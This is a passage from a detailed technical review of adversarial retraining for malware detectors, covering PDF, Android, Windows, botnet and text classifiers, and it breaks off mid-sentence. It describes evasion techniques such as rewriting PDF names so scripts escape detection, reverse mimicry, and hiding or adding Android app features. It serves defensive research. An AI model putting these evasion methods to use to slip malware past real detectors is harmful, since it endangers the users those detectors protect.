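MalGAN makes up for the missing scores by training a substitute detector, a neural network that imitates the real detector's labels. The substitute gives the attacker a probability that a file is malicious, and the attacker can calculate how each feature affects that probability. A second network, the generator, adds features to a malicious file's feature vector. Training adjusts the generator until the substitute gives the modified vectors a low probability of being malicious. The attack never removes a feature, so the malicious content should survive.

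Hu and Tan report that MalGAN cut detection to nearly zero and made it hard to defend a detector by retraining. Real-attack retraining also did poorly, with a robustness of 0% in most cases. After fixed-feature retraining, however, SL2013, Hidost and PDFRate-B all had a robustness of 100%.

The way the attack works may partly explain such extreme numbers. One generator modifies every file, so a combination of additions that fools the detector will probably work for nearly all the malware, and if the generator finds no such combination, nearly every attempt fails. A hundred seeds are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred separate searches. The 100% could mean that no combination of additions works, or only that the generator didn't find one.

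Tong and colleagues also never built the PDFs. They count MalGAN as a realizable attack because, at least for the two structural detectors, an attacker can add the objects that correspond to the new features. This is mostly right, but an object at /Metadata/Length can exist only if there is one at /Metadata. If the generator adds only the longer path, anyone who builds the file must also add the shorter one, and the real file's score will differ from the feature vector's.

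A model's robustness can differ greatly between feature vectors and the PDFs built from them. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) built real PDFs from the output of a gradient attack. Their models had an average robustness of 0.62% against the vectors and 94.25% against the files, because the changes often broke the PDF. Their attack could delete features, which is the usual way to break malware. MalGAN can't, so it would presumably break far fewer files. Still, the 0% for real-attack retraining was measured on vectors, and the figure for working PDFs could be somewhat higher.

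### Reverse mimicry

Reverse mimicry starts with a benign PDF and inserts a malicious script, so most of the file's features are already benign. Tong and colleagues took 500 such files, each with a self-contained script, from the researchers who devised the attack. In the sandbox, 376 of the files still showed malicious behavior. The table shows the share of those 376 that each detector caught.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate-R | PDFRate-B |
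|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-attack | 25% | 28% | 32% | 97% |
| Free-feature | 69% | 47% | 100% | 98% |
| Fixed-feature | 89% | 97% | undefined | 100% |
| JavaScript-set | 77% | 93% | undefined | 100% |
| Only the conserved features | 84% | 79% | undefined | 100% |

The three detectors other than PDFRate-B still missed at least two-thirds of the files after being retrained on real attacks. The study gives no figures for their original versions, so it is unclear whether training on EvadeML helped them a little, had no effect or made them worse.

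Against reverse mimicry, holding the conserved features fixed improved both structural detectors considerably and more than doubled Hidost's robustness. The automatic set of features also did better than the JavaScript set on both detectors. On SL2013, this is the reverse of their ranking under EvadeML. Reverse mimicry deletes nothing, so it is a more independent test of the automatic set than EvadeML was.

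However, all 376 files carry the same script. They show how the detectors perform on many different host documents, but provide little evidence about other scripts, which might leave different traces in the features.

The detectors that use only conserved features did worse than their results against EvadeML had suggested. EvadeML never evaded the SL2013 version, but 16% of the reverse mimicry files did, and 21% evaded the Hidost version. This happened because some of the files have the script at a path that is not among the detector's features, so the features that should reveal it stay at 0.

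Fixed-feature retraining made Hidost 18 percentage points more robust than using the conserved features alone. About 11 files evaded the retrained detector, compared with about 79 that evaded the conserved-feature detector.

It is not obvious how the retrained detector could catch the infected PDFs. If the script sits at an unlisted path and inserting it changes no other feature, the infected PDF has the same feature vector as the clean original, so the detector can catch it only by raising a false alarm on the original. If the detector flags the infected PDFs but not the originals, inserting the script must have changed some of the free features. Running the detector on the clean originals would show which explanation is right, but the study reports no such test.

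If an attack leaves no trace in the feature vector, retraining can't help, and the defender has to change the feature extractor. One option could be a single feature that records whether a script occurs anywhere in the file, similar to the merged features that Li and Vorobeychik recommend when attackers can substitute one feature for another. Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors based on structural paths may be inherently difficult to harden.

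Chen and colleagues obtained much worse results with their own version of reverse mimicry. They inserted suspicious objects from many different malicious PDFs into a benign one, and 250 of the resulting files still worked. Most of their detectors were neural networks that used features like Hidost's. One detector, adversarially retrained against an attacker who could insert or delete a single branch of the PDF's tree, caught none of the 250 files. Their best model, trained to tolerate insertions anywhere in the tree, caught 50.8%, with a false positive rate of 1.89%.

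None of these models held conserved features fixed, so the experiment doesn't contradict the 97% for Hidost. They were also retrained against a weaker attacker than the one Tong and colleagues assumed, which could change hundreds of features across the whole tree. But the 97% comes from one script, and Chen and colleagues used many, so it may not hold for reverse mimicry in general.

### Hiding the fixed features

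Tong and colleagues designed the custom attack to defeat the conserved features of PDFRate-B. The PDF format allows the same name to be written in more than one way. PDF readers treat all the versions alike, but PDFRate searches the raw bytes and recognizes only the usual one. The custom attack rewrites a few names in the malicious file so that the script still runs but PDFRate no longer counts it.

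The sandbox procedure had labeled these features conserved, but it only deletes and replaces objects, and never tries rewriting a name.

The version of PDFRate-B that uses only its four conserved features had 0% robustness. PDFRate-R had 30% robustness after real-attack retraining. Free-feature retraining gave both PDFRate detectors 100% robustness, which is less surprising because its simulated attacker may switch off the JavaScript features too.

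The 98% for PDFRate-B after fixed-feature retraining is surprising. The attacker changed the JavaScript features, which the defender had assumed no attacker could change, yet this barely reduced the detector's performance. In the earlier example with three features, hiding the script was enough to evade the retrained detector.

Tong and colleagues call the result remarkable but don't test an explanation for it. A likely explanation is that retraining also changes how the detector uses its free features. That small example used a linear classifier, in which JavaScript adds the same amount to the score of every file that contains it. An SVM with a curved boundary can treat JavaScript differently depending on the rest of the file. It can flag almost any file with a visible script, and still flag files without one if they otherwise resemble known malware.

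The training data can explain why the detector does both. About 14% of the malicious test files contain no JavaScript, and the share in the training data is presumably similar, so the detector was trained on many malicious files in which those features are 0. The retraining loop then adds malicious examples with unusual combinations of free features. Each example raises the score of all files near it, including those that differ from it only in the fixed features. With the γ used for SL2013 and Hidost, a difference of four features weakens a reference file's effect by only 1%, so a malicious PDF with hidden names is still close to many known malicious files.

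If this is right, the detector withstood the custom attack because the attack hides the script but changes little else, so the rest of the file doesn't look benign. Mimicry+ and MalGAN add benign features but leave the script visible. Tong and colleagues did not test an attack that both hides the script and adds benign features, which could produce a vector that no detector can distinguish from an ordinary document's.

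Reverse mimicry comes closest, because the host document supplies benign free features and the script is sometimes at a path the detector ignores. Of these five attacks, it also did best against fixed-feature retraining. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution, and may help only if they adequately capture what attackers can do.

### Why retraining on EvadeML carried over so badly

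Tong and colleagues conclude that training on a feature-space model gives more general robustness than training on a single real attack. They attribute this to how specific real attacks are. Several aspects of EvadeML's design may explain why its examples cover so little of the feature space.

EvadeML stops as soon as it has a working file that the detector labels benign. Many of its evasions therefore lie just past the decision boundary, and a small shift of the boundary is enough to correct them. The simulated attacker continues past the boundary, so its examples lie much deeper in the benign region. Mimicry+ also tries to place its examples there, which may be why it was so effective against a detector when the only evasions in the detector's training data were EvadeML's.

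EvadeML's evasions also tend to resemble each other, because it takes all the objects it inserts from a fixed collection of benign PDFs and tries successful sequences of changes again on other files. MalGAN can add any feature in the detector's list, including many that EvadeML may never have inserted during retraining.

EvadeML supplied far fewer examples than the simulated attack, and EvadeML's came from only 40 malicious files. Many of the simulated attack's vectors probably don't match any real PDF, but together they cover far more of the feature space where other attacks end up.

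A defender could fix some of these weaknesses by using more seeds, letting EvadeML continue past the threshold, or combining it with Mimicry+ and reverse mimicry, although this would make an already slow method slower. The study included none of these changes. It therefore shows that training on EvadeML in this particular way generalizes poorly, but not that real attacks always make worse training data than simulated ones.

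The robustness figures again do not count false alarms, so a detector that flags every file would score 100% against every attack. This favors free-feature retraining, which reduced accuracy on ordinary files more than retraining on EvadeML did. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier attempt at adversarial training on the Contagio files raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%.

Fixed-feature retraining preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary files, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0% and 100% under MalGAN. PDFRate-R's perfect scores after free-feature retraining are more doubtful. Checking them would require setting both retrained versions to the same false positive rate and running Mimicry+ again.

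## Attackers who adapt to the retrained model

An attacker facing a retrained detector can rerun the old attack on it, search more effectively for an evasion using the same kinds of changes, or make changes that the defender's attack model left out. Tong and colleagues reran the old attack when they tested EvadeML on each retrained PDF detector. Their custom attack went outside the defender's attack model by hiding features that the defender had assumed no attacker could change.

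*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) compares an attack to a device with knobs. An attacker can tune the existing knobs or add new ones. In an attack on an image classifier, for example, the attacker can tune the step size or add a new knob that rotates each image, which helps against defences that look for long series of nearly identical queries. A learning algorithm can do the tuning, but in 2023 a person still had to invent the new knobs.

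### Rerunning the attack on the new model

McFadden and colleagues tested all three kinds of adaptation on Android malware. They retrained seven detectors, ranging from a linear SVM to neural networks, on 10,000 binary features such as permissions and calls to system functions. The attacker's capability set, the changes it can make to an app without breaking it, consists of inserting any of 3,143 pieces of harmless code.

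The attacker then has to choose which pieces to insert. The greedy attacker, devised by Pierazzi and colleagues, starts with the pieces expected to lower the detector's score the most. The learned attacker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on many malicious apps, with a reward for every drop in the score. After training, it chooses each piece based on the features the app already has. Both are white-box attackers in the retraining experiments.

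After the detectors had been through 15 rounds of retraining against the learned attacker, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against each one. The new attackers' average success rate was 9.9%. In another test, which covered three years of new malware, the learned attacker evaded the retrained detectors 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for detectors without retraining. But that attacker dated from the original training period and had never trained against the retrained detectors.

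The two tests also cover different periods, three years for the outdated attacker and two for the new one. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because detectors become easier to evade as they age. In black-box tests on detectors without retraining, the learned attacker's success rate rose from 79% on malware from the year after training to 95% on malware from two years later.

The three-year test compared ways of keeping a detector up to date. Monthly updates with 400 newly labeled apps improved detection of new malware, but they raised the outdated attacker's success rate against the hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh evasions to each update brought that rate down to 0.6%. An up-to-date attacker could presumably do at least as well as the 19.4%, but the 0.6% is much less informative because it shows only that an outdated attack fails.

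Replaying finished evasions is an even weaker test. In another set of black-box experiments, McFadden and colleagues trained the learned attacker on a substitute detector. The apps it prepared against that substitute evaded the real detector 43.3% of the time. When the attacker could keep modifying each app and ask the real detector for up to 20 labels, it succeeded 78.8% of the time.

The experiments in *How to Train your Antivirus* meet the stricter standard, because the final test trains a new attacker from scratch against the finished model. The model is a component of a well-known commercial antivirus product. It classifies sandbox reports, which list the files, registry keys and system functions that a program used. The simulated attacker could add entries of any kind and replace any except system functions, but could not remove any. The results after 15 rounds of attack and retraining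 were:

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unattacked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Only the permitted changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so an attacker can rewrite most of it within these limits. Retraining on the permitted changes stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing accuracy, while retraining on gradient-based attacks barely helped.

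The test is also narrow in other ways. The malware came from only three families. The attacker edited reports instead of programs, because running every variant in the sandbox would have taken about seven years. The study also excludes removals on the grounds that they require the source code, even though the attackers it names include malware authors, who have that code.

In a second experiment, the model sorted malware into families. After retraining, it relied most on system functions, the only kind of entry the attacker could not replace. The earlier three-feature example showed the same shift toward unchangeable features. This shift makes sense if attackers really cannot replace system functions, but an attacker who found a way to replace or hide them would be altering the evidence the model now relies on most.

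The success rates near zero also depend on how well the attacker searched. *How to Train your Antivirus* proves that a model's robustness equals the failure rate of the best possible attacker with a given set of capabilities, but reinforcement learning may not find that attacker.

### Searching better with the same changes

McFadden and colleagues measured how much the search matters by hardening each detector twice, once with the greedy attacker and once with the learned one. They then ran both attackers, which used the same pieces of code, against both versions. The table shows attack success rates for three of the detectors and the average of all seven. HCC is a neural network.

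| Detector | Hardened with greedy: greedy attack | Hardened with greedy: learned attack | Hardened with learned: greedy attack | Hardened with learned: learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| HCC | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| Average of all seven | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest shows most clearly the risk of testing a model only against the attack used to harden it. A defender who hardened the forest with the greedy attack and tested it with the same attack would report 92% robustness, but the learned attacker, which has no additional capabilities, reduces that to 23%.

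On the linear SVM, 15 rounds of greedy retraining didn't stop even the greedy attack. The same kind of SVM did well after training on the learned attacker's evasions, so a linear model can be fairly robust here, and the problem must have been the greedy attack's examples.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. The greedy attacker always makes the same choice in the same situation, so each round concentrates on a few pieces of code. The learned attacker makes partly random choices during training, and the defender keeps every evasion the attacker finds. The detector therefore trains on many modified versions of each malicious app. The number of examples may matter as well as their variety.

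The learned attacker is not always the stronger one. After HCC was hardened with the learned attacker, that attacker evaded it only 18.2% of the time, but the simpler greedy attack evaded it 51.2% of the time. If we count only the more successful attack against each detector, the average success rate is 16.6% after hardening with the learned attacker and 65.7% after hardening with the greedy one. An attacker who tried both on every app could succeed more often.

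Hardening with the learned attacker also lowered the detector's F1 score more than hardening with the greedy attacker did. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware that the detector catches. In the first month after training, the average F1 was 80.4 without retraining, 77.3 after hardening with the greedy attacker and 74.8 after hardening with the learned one.

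The loss in performance varied widely between detectors. SecSVM, an SVM that limits the weight of any single feature, fell from 78.7 to 60.8 with the learned attacker, while the random forest lost only 1.5 points and became the most robust of the seven. Over three years the average F1 rose slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the disguised apps resemble some later malware. These scores don't show whether the detectors would meet the 0.1% limit on false positives.

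A more careful search can also overturn a good result without any retraining. Fifteen gradient-based attacks had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time against the Android detector PAD-SMA, even with no limit on the number of changes. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* reports a new attack that succeeded 94.56% of the time without a limit and 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features. A standard gradient attack reached 79.9% in the same study, so much of the increase may come from running attacks more carefully rather than from the new attack.

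Even the method of rounding fractional feature values to 0 or 1 mattered. One older attack beat PAD-SMA 8.25% of the time with an established rounding method and 36.82% of the time with a better one. The success rates of these attacks show that earlier tests had overestimated PAD-SMA's robustness to attacks of this kind. They don't show how many working apps would get through, because all these attacks edit feature vectors.

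### Changes left out of training

Much of an attack's strength can come from its capability set. In McFadden and colleagues' black-box experiments, an attacker that inserted pieces of code at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, about as often as two published attacks that choose changes by their effect on the score (56.6% and 61.5%). A defender who considers only how attackers search for changes may therefore overlook the larger danger, which is the set of changes available to them.

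To test this, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the capability set, then gave the attacker the other half in steps of 10% of the full set. The learned attacker trained anew at each step. Its success rates at the beginning and end were:

| Detectors hardened with | Attacker has the same half | Attacker has the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attacker | 49.5% | 96.1% |
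| Learned attacker | 8.7% | 91.3% |

When the attacker and defender had the same changes available, retraining with the better search lowered the attack's success rate by about 41 percentage points more than retraining with the weaker search. When the attacker had the full set of changes, that difference fell to about five points, and both retrained detectors were almost as easy to evade as one without retraining.

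An attacker with the full set of code evaded detectors trained on that same set only 9.9% of the time, so the larger choice of code does not by itself explain the jump. Retraining can handle the additional changes once the defender knows about them, but it gives little protection beforehand.

This is close to what happens when a defender wrongly treats a feature as fixed. If no piece of code in the training half adds a certain feature, none of the training evasions adds it. The detector can then use that feature as a sign of a harmless app, and the next attacker may be able to add it. The split is probably a milder test than fixing features outright, because some held-out pieces may add features that the training half also covers.

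Retraining can make an overlooked change more dangerous. In the earlier example, hiding the script defeated only the retrained detector. The effect is not always this bad, since the hardened detectors in the Android experiments still did slightly better than unhardened ones against the full set.

A capability set that only allows adding code treats every feature the malware already has as fixed, so it omits attacks that hide those features. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that can also hide existing features by renaming parts of an app, encrypting web addresses and disguising calls to system functions. In a white-box test, the attack evaded SecSVM with all 100 malicious apps, changing an average of 6.2 features. Of 50 modified apps run on a phone and compared with the originals, 46 behaved the same way.

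Scano and colleagues did not test DroidBreaker against an adversarially retrained detector, so its success rate against one is unknown. But a detector retrained only against added code has had no training on examples with hidden features, and may well have come to rely on the features that DroidBreaker hides.

Their study also casts some doubt on attacks that insert code from other apps. When they reran the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues against a standard detector, the original program built only four of 100 modified apps, and none of the four ran. After two repairs, all 50 apps they tested ran, but at most 38 kept their original behavior. The inserted code also changed 20.7 features per app, compared with the predicted 5.0.

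McFadden and colleagues take their pieces of code from the same line of research and don't build and run every modified app, so some of their successful attacks might produce broken apps. That would make the reported success rates too high. The comparisons between attackers should be more reliable, because all of these attackers draw on the same pieces.

### Two attacks with little in common

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested whether training on one family of attacks gives some protection against another, using a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware every month. The detector turns each program into an image and classifies the image.

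The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack follows the gradient to change every pixel slightly, whether or not the program would still run. MalGuise edits the program itself by inserting, near function calls, instructions that do nothing, which changes only parts of the image. The researchers ran both attacks again against each hardened detector. The results below are averages over five months, and those for PGD come from the most robust of three training variants.

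| Attack used in training | Success of PGD with large changes | Success of MalGuise | Unattacked malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, large changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, on old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD left MalGuise's success roughly unchanged, with differences well within the month-to-month variation.

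The evidence about MalGuise is weaker because the attack rarely evaded even the original detector, so retraining could improve little. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector. The researchers suspect that the image classifier is insensitive to small local changes. An attack that made larger or more widespread edits to the program might have given a different result.

Robustness didn't carry over well even between PGD attacks of different sizes. Against the detector trained on small changes, equally small changes succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but the success rate rose to 75.9% when the attacker could change each pixel four times as much. A limit on the size of changes is thus an assumption about the attacker's capabilities, just like a list of fixed features or the penalty λ in the PDF study.

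### What a fair test needs

To measure robustness, a defender should train or run the attack from scratch against the final model. The defender should test again after any later update, because the rise from 0.1% to 19.4% came after routine updates.

The defender should run several attacks, because the best search differs between detectors, and count a malicious item as evading detection if any attack succeeds. It also helps to increase each attack's running time until its success rate stops rising. The defender should first check that each attack works on the original detector, since an attack that fails there will also fail on the retrained one, whether or not retraining worked.

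The attacker in a test also needs capabilities that the defender did not use in training. A defender with a long list of possible changes can hold some back from training, as McFadden and colleagues did, and report how the attacker's success rate grows as more of them become available. This gives some idea of how quickly protection fades, although the held-back changes still come from a list the defender already knows. Some classifiers can rule out evasion by any addition, including additions nobody has thought of, but only because of their design.

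To test a detector retrained with fixed features, the defender can let the attack change those features, one at a time and in groups. SL2013 has eight of them, so there are only 255 combinations, and feature-space attacks are fast enough to try them all. A successful attack would show which assumptions the detector's robustness depends on most, and therefore where to look for real ways around them. It would not prove that the detector is vulnerable, because many of the resulting vectors would describe malware that no longer works. The defender could then try to exploit those weaknesses with real files, for example by using a version of EvadeML that can also rewrite tag names and move scripts to other paths.

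Someone then has to confirm that the modified malware still works, ideally by comparing its behavior with the original's, as Scano and colleagues did. An app that still installs and opens may have lost its malicious function.

The original and hardened detectors must be compared at the same false positive rate. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* sets a separate threshold for each detector to achieve this. It also attacks only malware that every detector catches when it is unmodified, because otherwise a detector that catches only the most obvious malware would face an easier test than one that also catches subtle cases. However, this limits the test to malware that even the least accurate detector recognizes. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, that left between 54 and 257 programs a month, out of more than a thousand.

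## Whether feature-space retraining stops real attacks in other domains

Outside PDF malware, the evidence is mixed. Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened models for three tasks, once with an unrealistic attack and once with a realistic one. For each task, they used the same number of training examples from each attack and tested the models against a realistic attack. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of attacked items that the model still classifies correctly.

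| Task | Test attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic attack | Hardened with realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.8% | 95.2% |

Retraining on unrealistic examples worked as well as retraining on realistic ones for botnets, gave about a third of the benefit for film reviews, and did not help for malware.

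### Botnet traffic

The botnet detectors were neural networks trained on traffic from three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. The unrealistic attack was PGD, which ignores how features depend on each other. None of the vectors it produced satisfied the known constraints on such traffic, while all of FENCE's did. Min-max training on either attack raised robust accuracy against FENCE to 100% for all three botnets, although the paper's discussion gives 99.7%.

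PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did. For Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE.

The 100% is limited evidence of protection against real attacks, because FENCE edits feature vectors too. Dyrmishi and colleagues count it as realistic because someone could always turn its vectors back into traffic. PGD and FENCE also both follow the gradient of the network they attack, so they likely exploit the same weaknesses. MoEvA2, the constrained attack by Simonetto and colleagues, would have been a more independent test because it doesn't need gradients.

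One of the detectors performed poorly even without an attack. Its AUC on Rbot traffic was 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5, but it withstood FENCE 85% of the time before any hardening.

PGD, though labelled "unconstrained", may also have been restricted. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that it changed all the mutable features, which suggests that it left the immutable ones alone. If so, the experiment tested training with fixed features (324 of the 756, going by the earlier botnet experiments), and the training worked even though the attack ignored every relation between the remaining features.

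### Text

The text models classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells the words that most affect the classifier's output, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces such words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's.

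Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested the models against PWWS, another synonym attack, which none of the models had trained on. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each kind of training added.

| Dataset | TextFooler test: trained on misspellings | TextFooler test: trained on synonyms | PWWS test: trained on misspellings | PWWS test: trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
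| Film reviews | 3.9 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 15.3 |
| Offensive tweets | 7.6 | 31.7 | 9.6 | 26.5 |
| News | 1.2 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Training on misspellings gave 12% to 31% of the gain from training on synonyms when the attack was TextFooler, and 36% to 56% when it was PWWS. The PWWS comparison is fairer because the synonym model had been trained on TextFooler itself. But PWWS also swaps synonyms, so the comparison still favors that model.

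Training for up to 20 epochs instead of five, with four times as many misspelled examples, did not close the gap. None of these models is robust in practice. The best result in the experiment was 46%, for news stories under PWWS.

### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. AIMED uses genetic search to edit real Windows programs and a sandbox to check that they still work. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked 1,500 malicious files with each method, added the results to the training data and retrained once.

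| Attack used in retraining | Robust accuracy against AIMED | Accuracy on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.25% | 90.60% |
| PGD | 76.83% | 90.60% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 75.35% | 90.71% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 75.75% | 90.60% |
| AIMED | 95.24% | 91.20% |

With about 1,070 malicious test files, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points either way, so none of the three feature-space attacks made a detectable difference. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 changed nothing. (*How to Train your Antivirus* warns that adversarial training could reduce robustness in the real world, but the slight drops for MoEvA2 are too small to be evidence of that.)

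Of these attacks, the constrained version of MoEvA2 is the most similar to the one used in fixed-feature retraining. It kept the immutable features fixed and preserved relations between features. For example, a vector could not mark more imported functions as present than the recorded total. All of its vectors satisfied the constraints, compared with 2% for the unconstrained version. Retraining still failed, even though the constraints were apparently correct.

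One reason is that the constraints ruled out very little, since only 141 of the 24,222 features (0.6%) were immutable. Constraints also only limit which changes are possible, and the changes actually made depend on the search. MoEvA2 changed almost nothing except the features that record byte frequencies, probably because these are the easiest to change without breaking a rule. AIMED changed byte frequencies too, but it also changed many of the features that record which system functions a program imports. It changed 266 features in every example. The training data for the forest retrained on MoEvA2 included almost no malware with altered imports.

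Some features that the constraints allowed to change did not matter. AIMED never changed the features for imported libraries, because none of its edits adds a library.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also limited MoEvA2's changes to a size that was enough to evade the original forest but far smaller than the changes AIMED made. The simulated attacker in the PDF study had a generous budget, and Tong and colleagues ran it again after every retraining. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained only once with MoEvA2, and one round was also too few for the DCRat malware. The lack of repetition can't be the whole explanation, since one round with AIMED was enough, but nobody has shown that retraining with the constrained attack would still fail with a larger budget and repeated rounds.

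### Direction, size and choice of features

To explain the three outcomes, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that each pair of attacks made to the same item. If δ is the change made by the realistic attack and δ′ the change made by the unrealistic one, the cosine similarity is

cos(δ, δ′) = (δ · δ′) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖)

It is 1 if both attacks move the item in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. For the size of a change, they define a measure called aggressiveness:

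aggressiveness = (distance from the original to the modified item) / (distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified item of the target class)

A malicious file with an aggressiveness of 1 has moved as far as the nearest benign file, though not necessarily toward it.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
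| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (MoEvA2) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row is clearly different from the others. Its cosine of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees, compared with 14 to 28 degrees for the other tasks, and AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large as MoEvA2's. A few extreme files may account for that ratio. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the 629 almost certainly belongs to AIMED.

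The direction and size of the attacks' changes do not explain why retraining worked so much better for botnet detection than for text. The two text attacks changed inputs in similar directions and by nearly equal amounts, yet training on misspellings gave only a small gain. On Neris and Virut, FENCE's changes were four times as large as PGD's, but PGD training worked perfectly. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because the absolute differences are small, but a fourfold difference seems too large for that description.

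For text, they offer the further explanation that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's and so cover weaknesses that the misspellings miss. Their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews but only 6% higher on harmless tweets. The measure also sums distances over all the successful examples, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher value even if its examples are no more varied.

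The choice of changed features fits the botnet result better. PGD changed every mutable feature a little, while FENCE made large changes to only two. Both changed one feature more than any other, the number of bytes sent from port 443, a port that botnets commonly exploit. A detector that stops relying on this number has fixed its main weakness, whichever attack revealed it. A text classifier has no such single weakness, because almost any influential word has synonyms. This would explain why partial overlap was enough for botnets and not for text, but it is a guess that the experiments don't test.

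The researchers also changed several things at once. The botnet detectors were neural networks with full min-max training, the text classifiers were fine-tuned using less computation, and the malware detector was a random forest retrained once. The domains with more thorough training also had better results.

### Android: robust to one real attack and not to another

Bostani and colleagues avoided much of this confusion by studying only Android malware and varying one choice at a time, which required more than 1,000 models and over six months of computing. They used min-max training on neural networks, linear SVMs and decision trees. Each model's input was either Drebin, a sparse set of 10,000 binary features selected from about 1.5 million, or Ramda, a dense set of 379 binary features.

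They tested the models with two attacks that produce working apps. One is the greedy attacker of Pierazzi and colleagues, which knows the whole model. The other, EvadeDroid, knows nothing about the model's internals and relies on its answers to queries. For training, they used these two attacks as well as PGD and JSMA, two gradient attacks that edit vectors without regard for realism. The results for the neural network with Drebin features were:

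| Attack used in training | Robustness to the greedy attacker | Robustness to EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attacker (real apps) | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA (unrealistic vectors) | 59.3% | 48.4% |

The caption describes these figures as robustness gained from training, so the 0.3% may mean that training on the greedy attacker added almost nothing to any robustness the network already had, rather than that EvadeDroid almost always succeeded. Under either reading, training on one realizable attack gave practically no protection against another, while training on impossible vectors protected against both.

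The PDF detectors showed the same pattern when training on EvadeML failed to stop MalGAN. This result repeats it with a different file format, learning algorithm and research group. The cause is probably similar, since the greedy attacker keeps choosing the same few pieces of code, as the REPLICANT experiments showed. EvadeDroid modifies apps in other ways, so it can change features that did not change in the greedy attacker's examples.

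Unrealistic examples are not better in general. On Ramda, neural networks trained on EvadeDroid withstood both attacks well. Bostani and colleagues compared how often each feature changed in training and in the attack, and found that EvadeDroid's training examples, like JSMA's, changed many of the features that both attacks rely on. This agrees with the botnet result and suggests checking which features the training examples change before checking whether they describe real apps.

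These results contradict some earlier work. Bostani and colleagues report that the 2025 extended version of Pierazzi and colleagues' study found that training on realizable examples makes malware detectors more robust than training on unrealizable ones. Lucas and colleagues (2023), whose detectors read the raw bytes of a program, found that training on unrealistic attacks can make detectors adequately robust but greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. The new experiments suggest that both findings depend on the features and the model.

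### What realizable examples do for ordinary accuracy

Realizable examples have a clearer advantage on unattacked apps. The table shows F1 scores for five of the six combinations of model and features.

| Model and features | No hardening | PGD | JSMA | Greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
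| Neural network, Ramda | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear SVM, Ramda | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, Ramda | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

Training on PGD lowered the performance of the linear SVM with Ramda features by almost 20 points, while training on the greedy attacker lowered it by 0.4. Training on any of the attacks hardly lowered the neural networks' performance. Bostani and colleagues think that unrealistic examples create an artificial overlap between the classes, as in the earlier three-feature example, which only a flexible model can work around.

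Holding the conserved features fixed helped PDF detectors in a similar way. The Android results suggest that this benefit depends on the model, and that a defender with a deep network may have little accuracy to recover. However, the F1 score doesn't measure performance specifically at very low false positive rates, where free-feature retraining harmed the PDF detectors most.

### Small feature sets and sensitive settings

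Models with different starting points are hard to compare, because one that already resists most attacks has little left to gain. Bostani and colleagues therefore use relative robustness:

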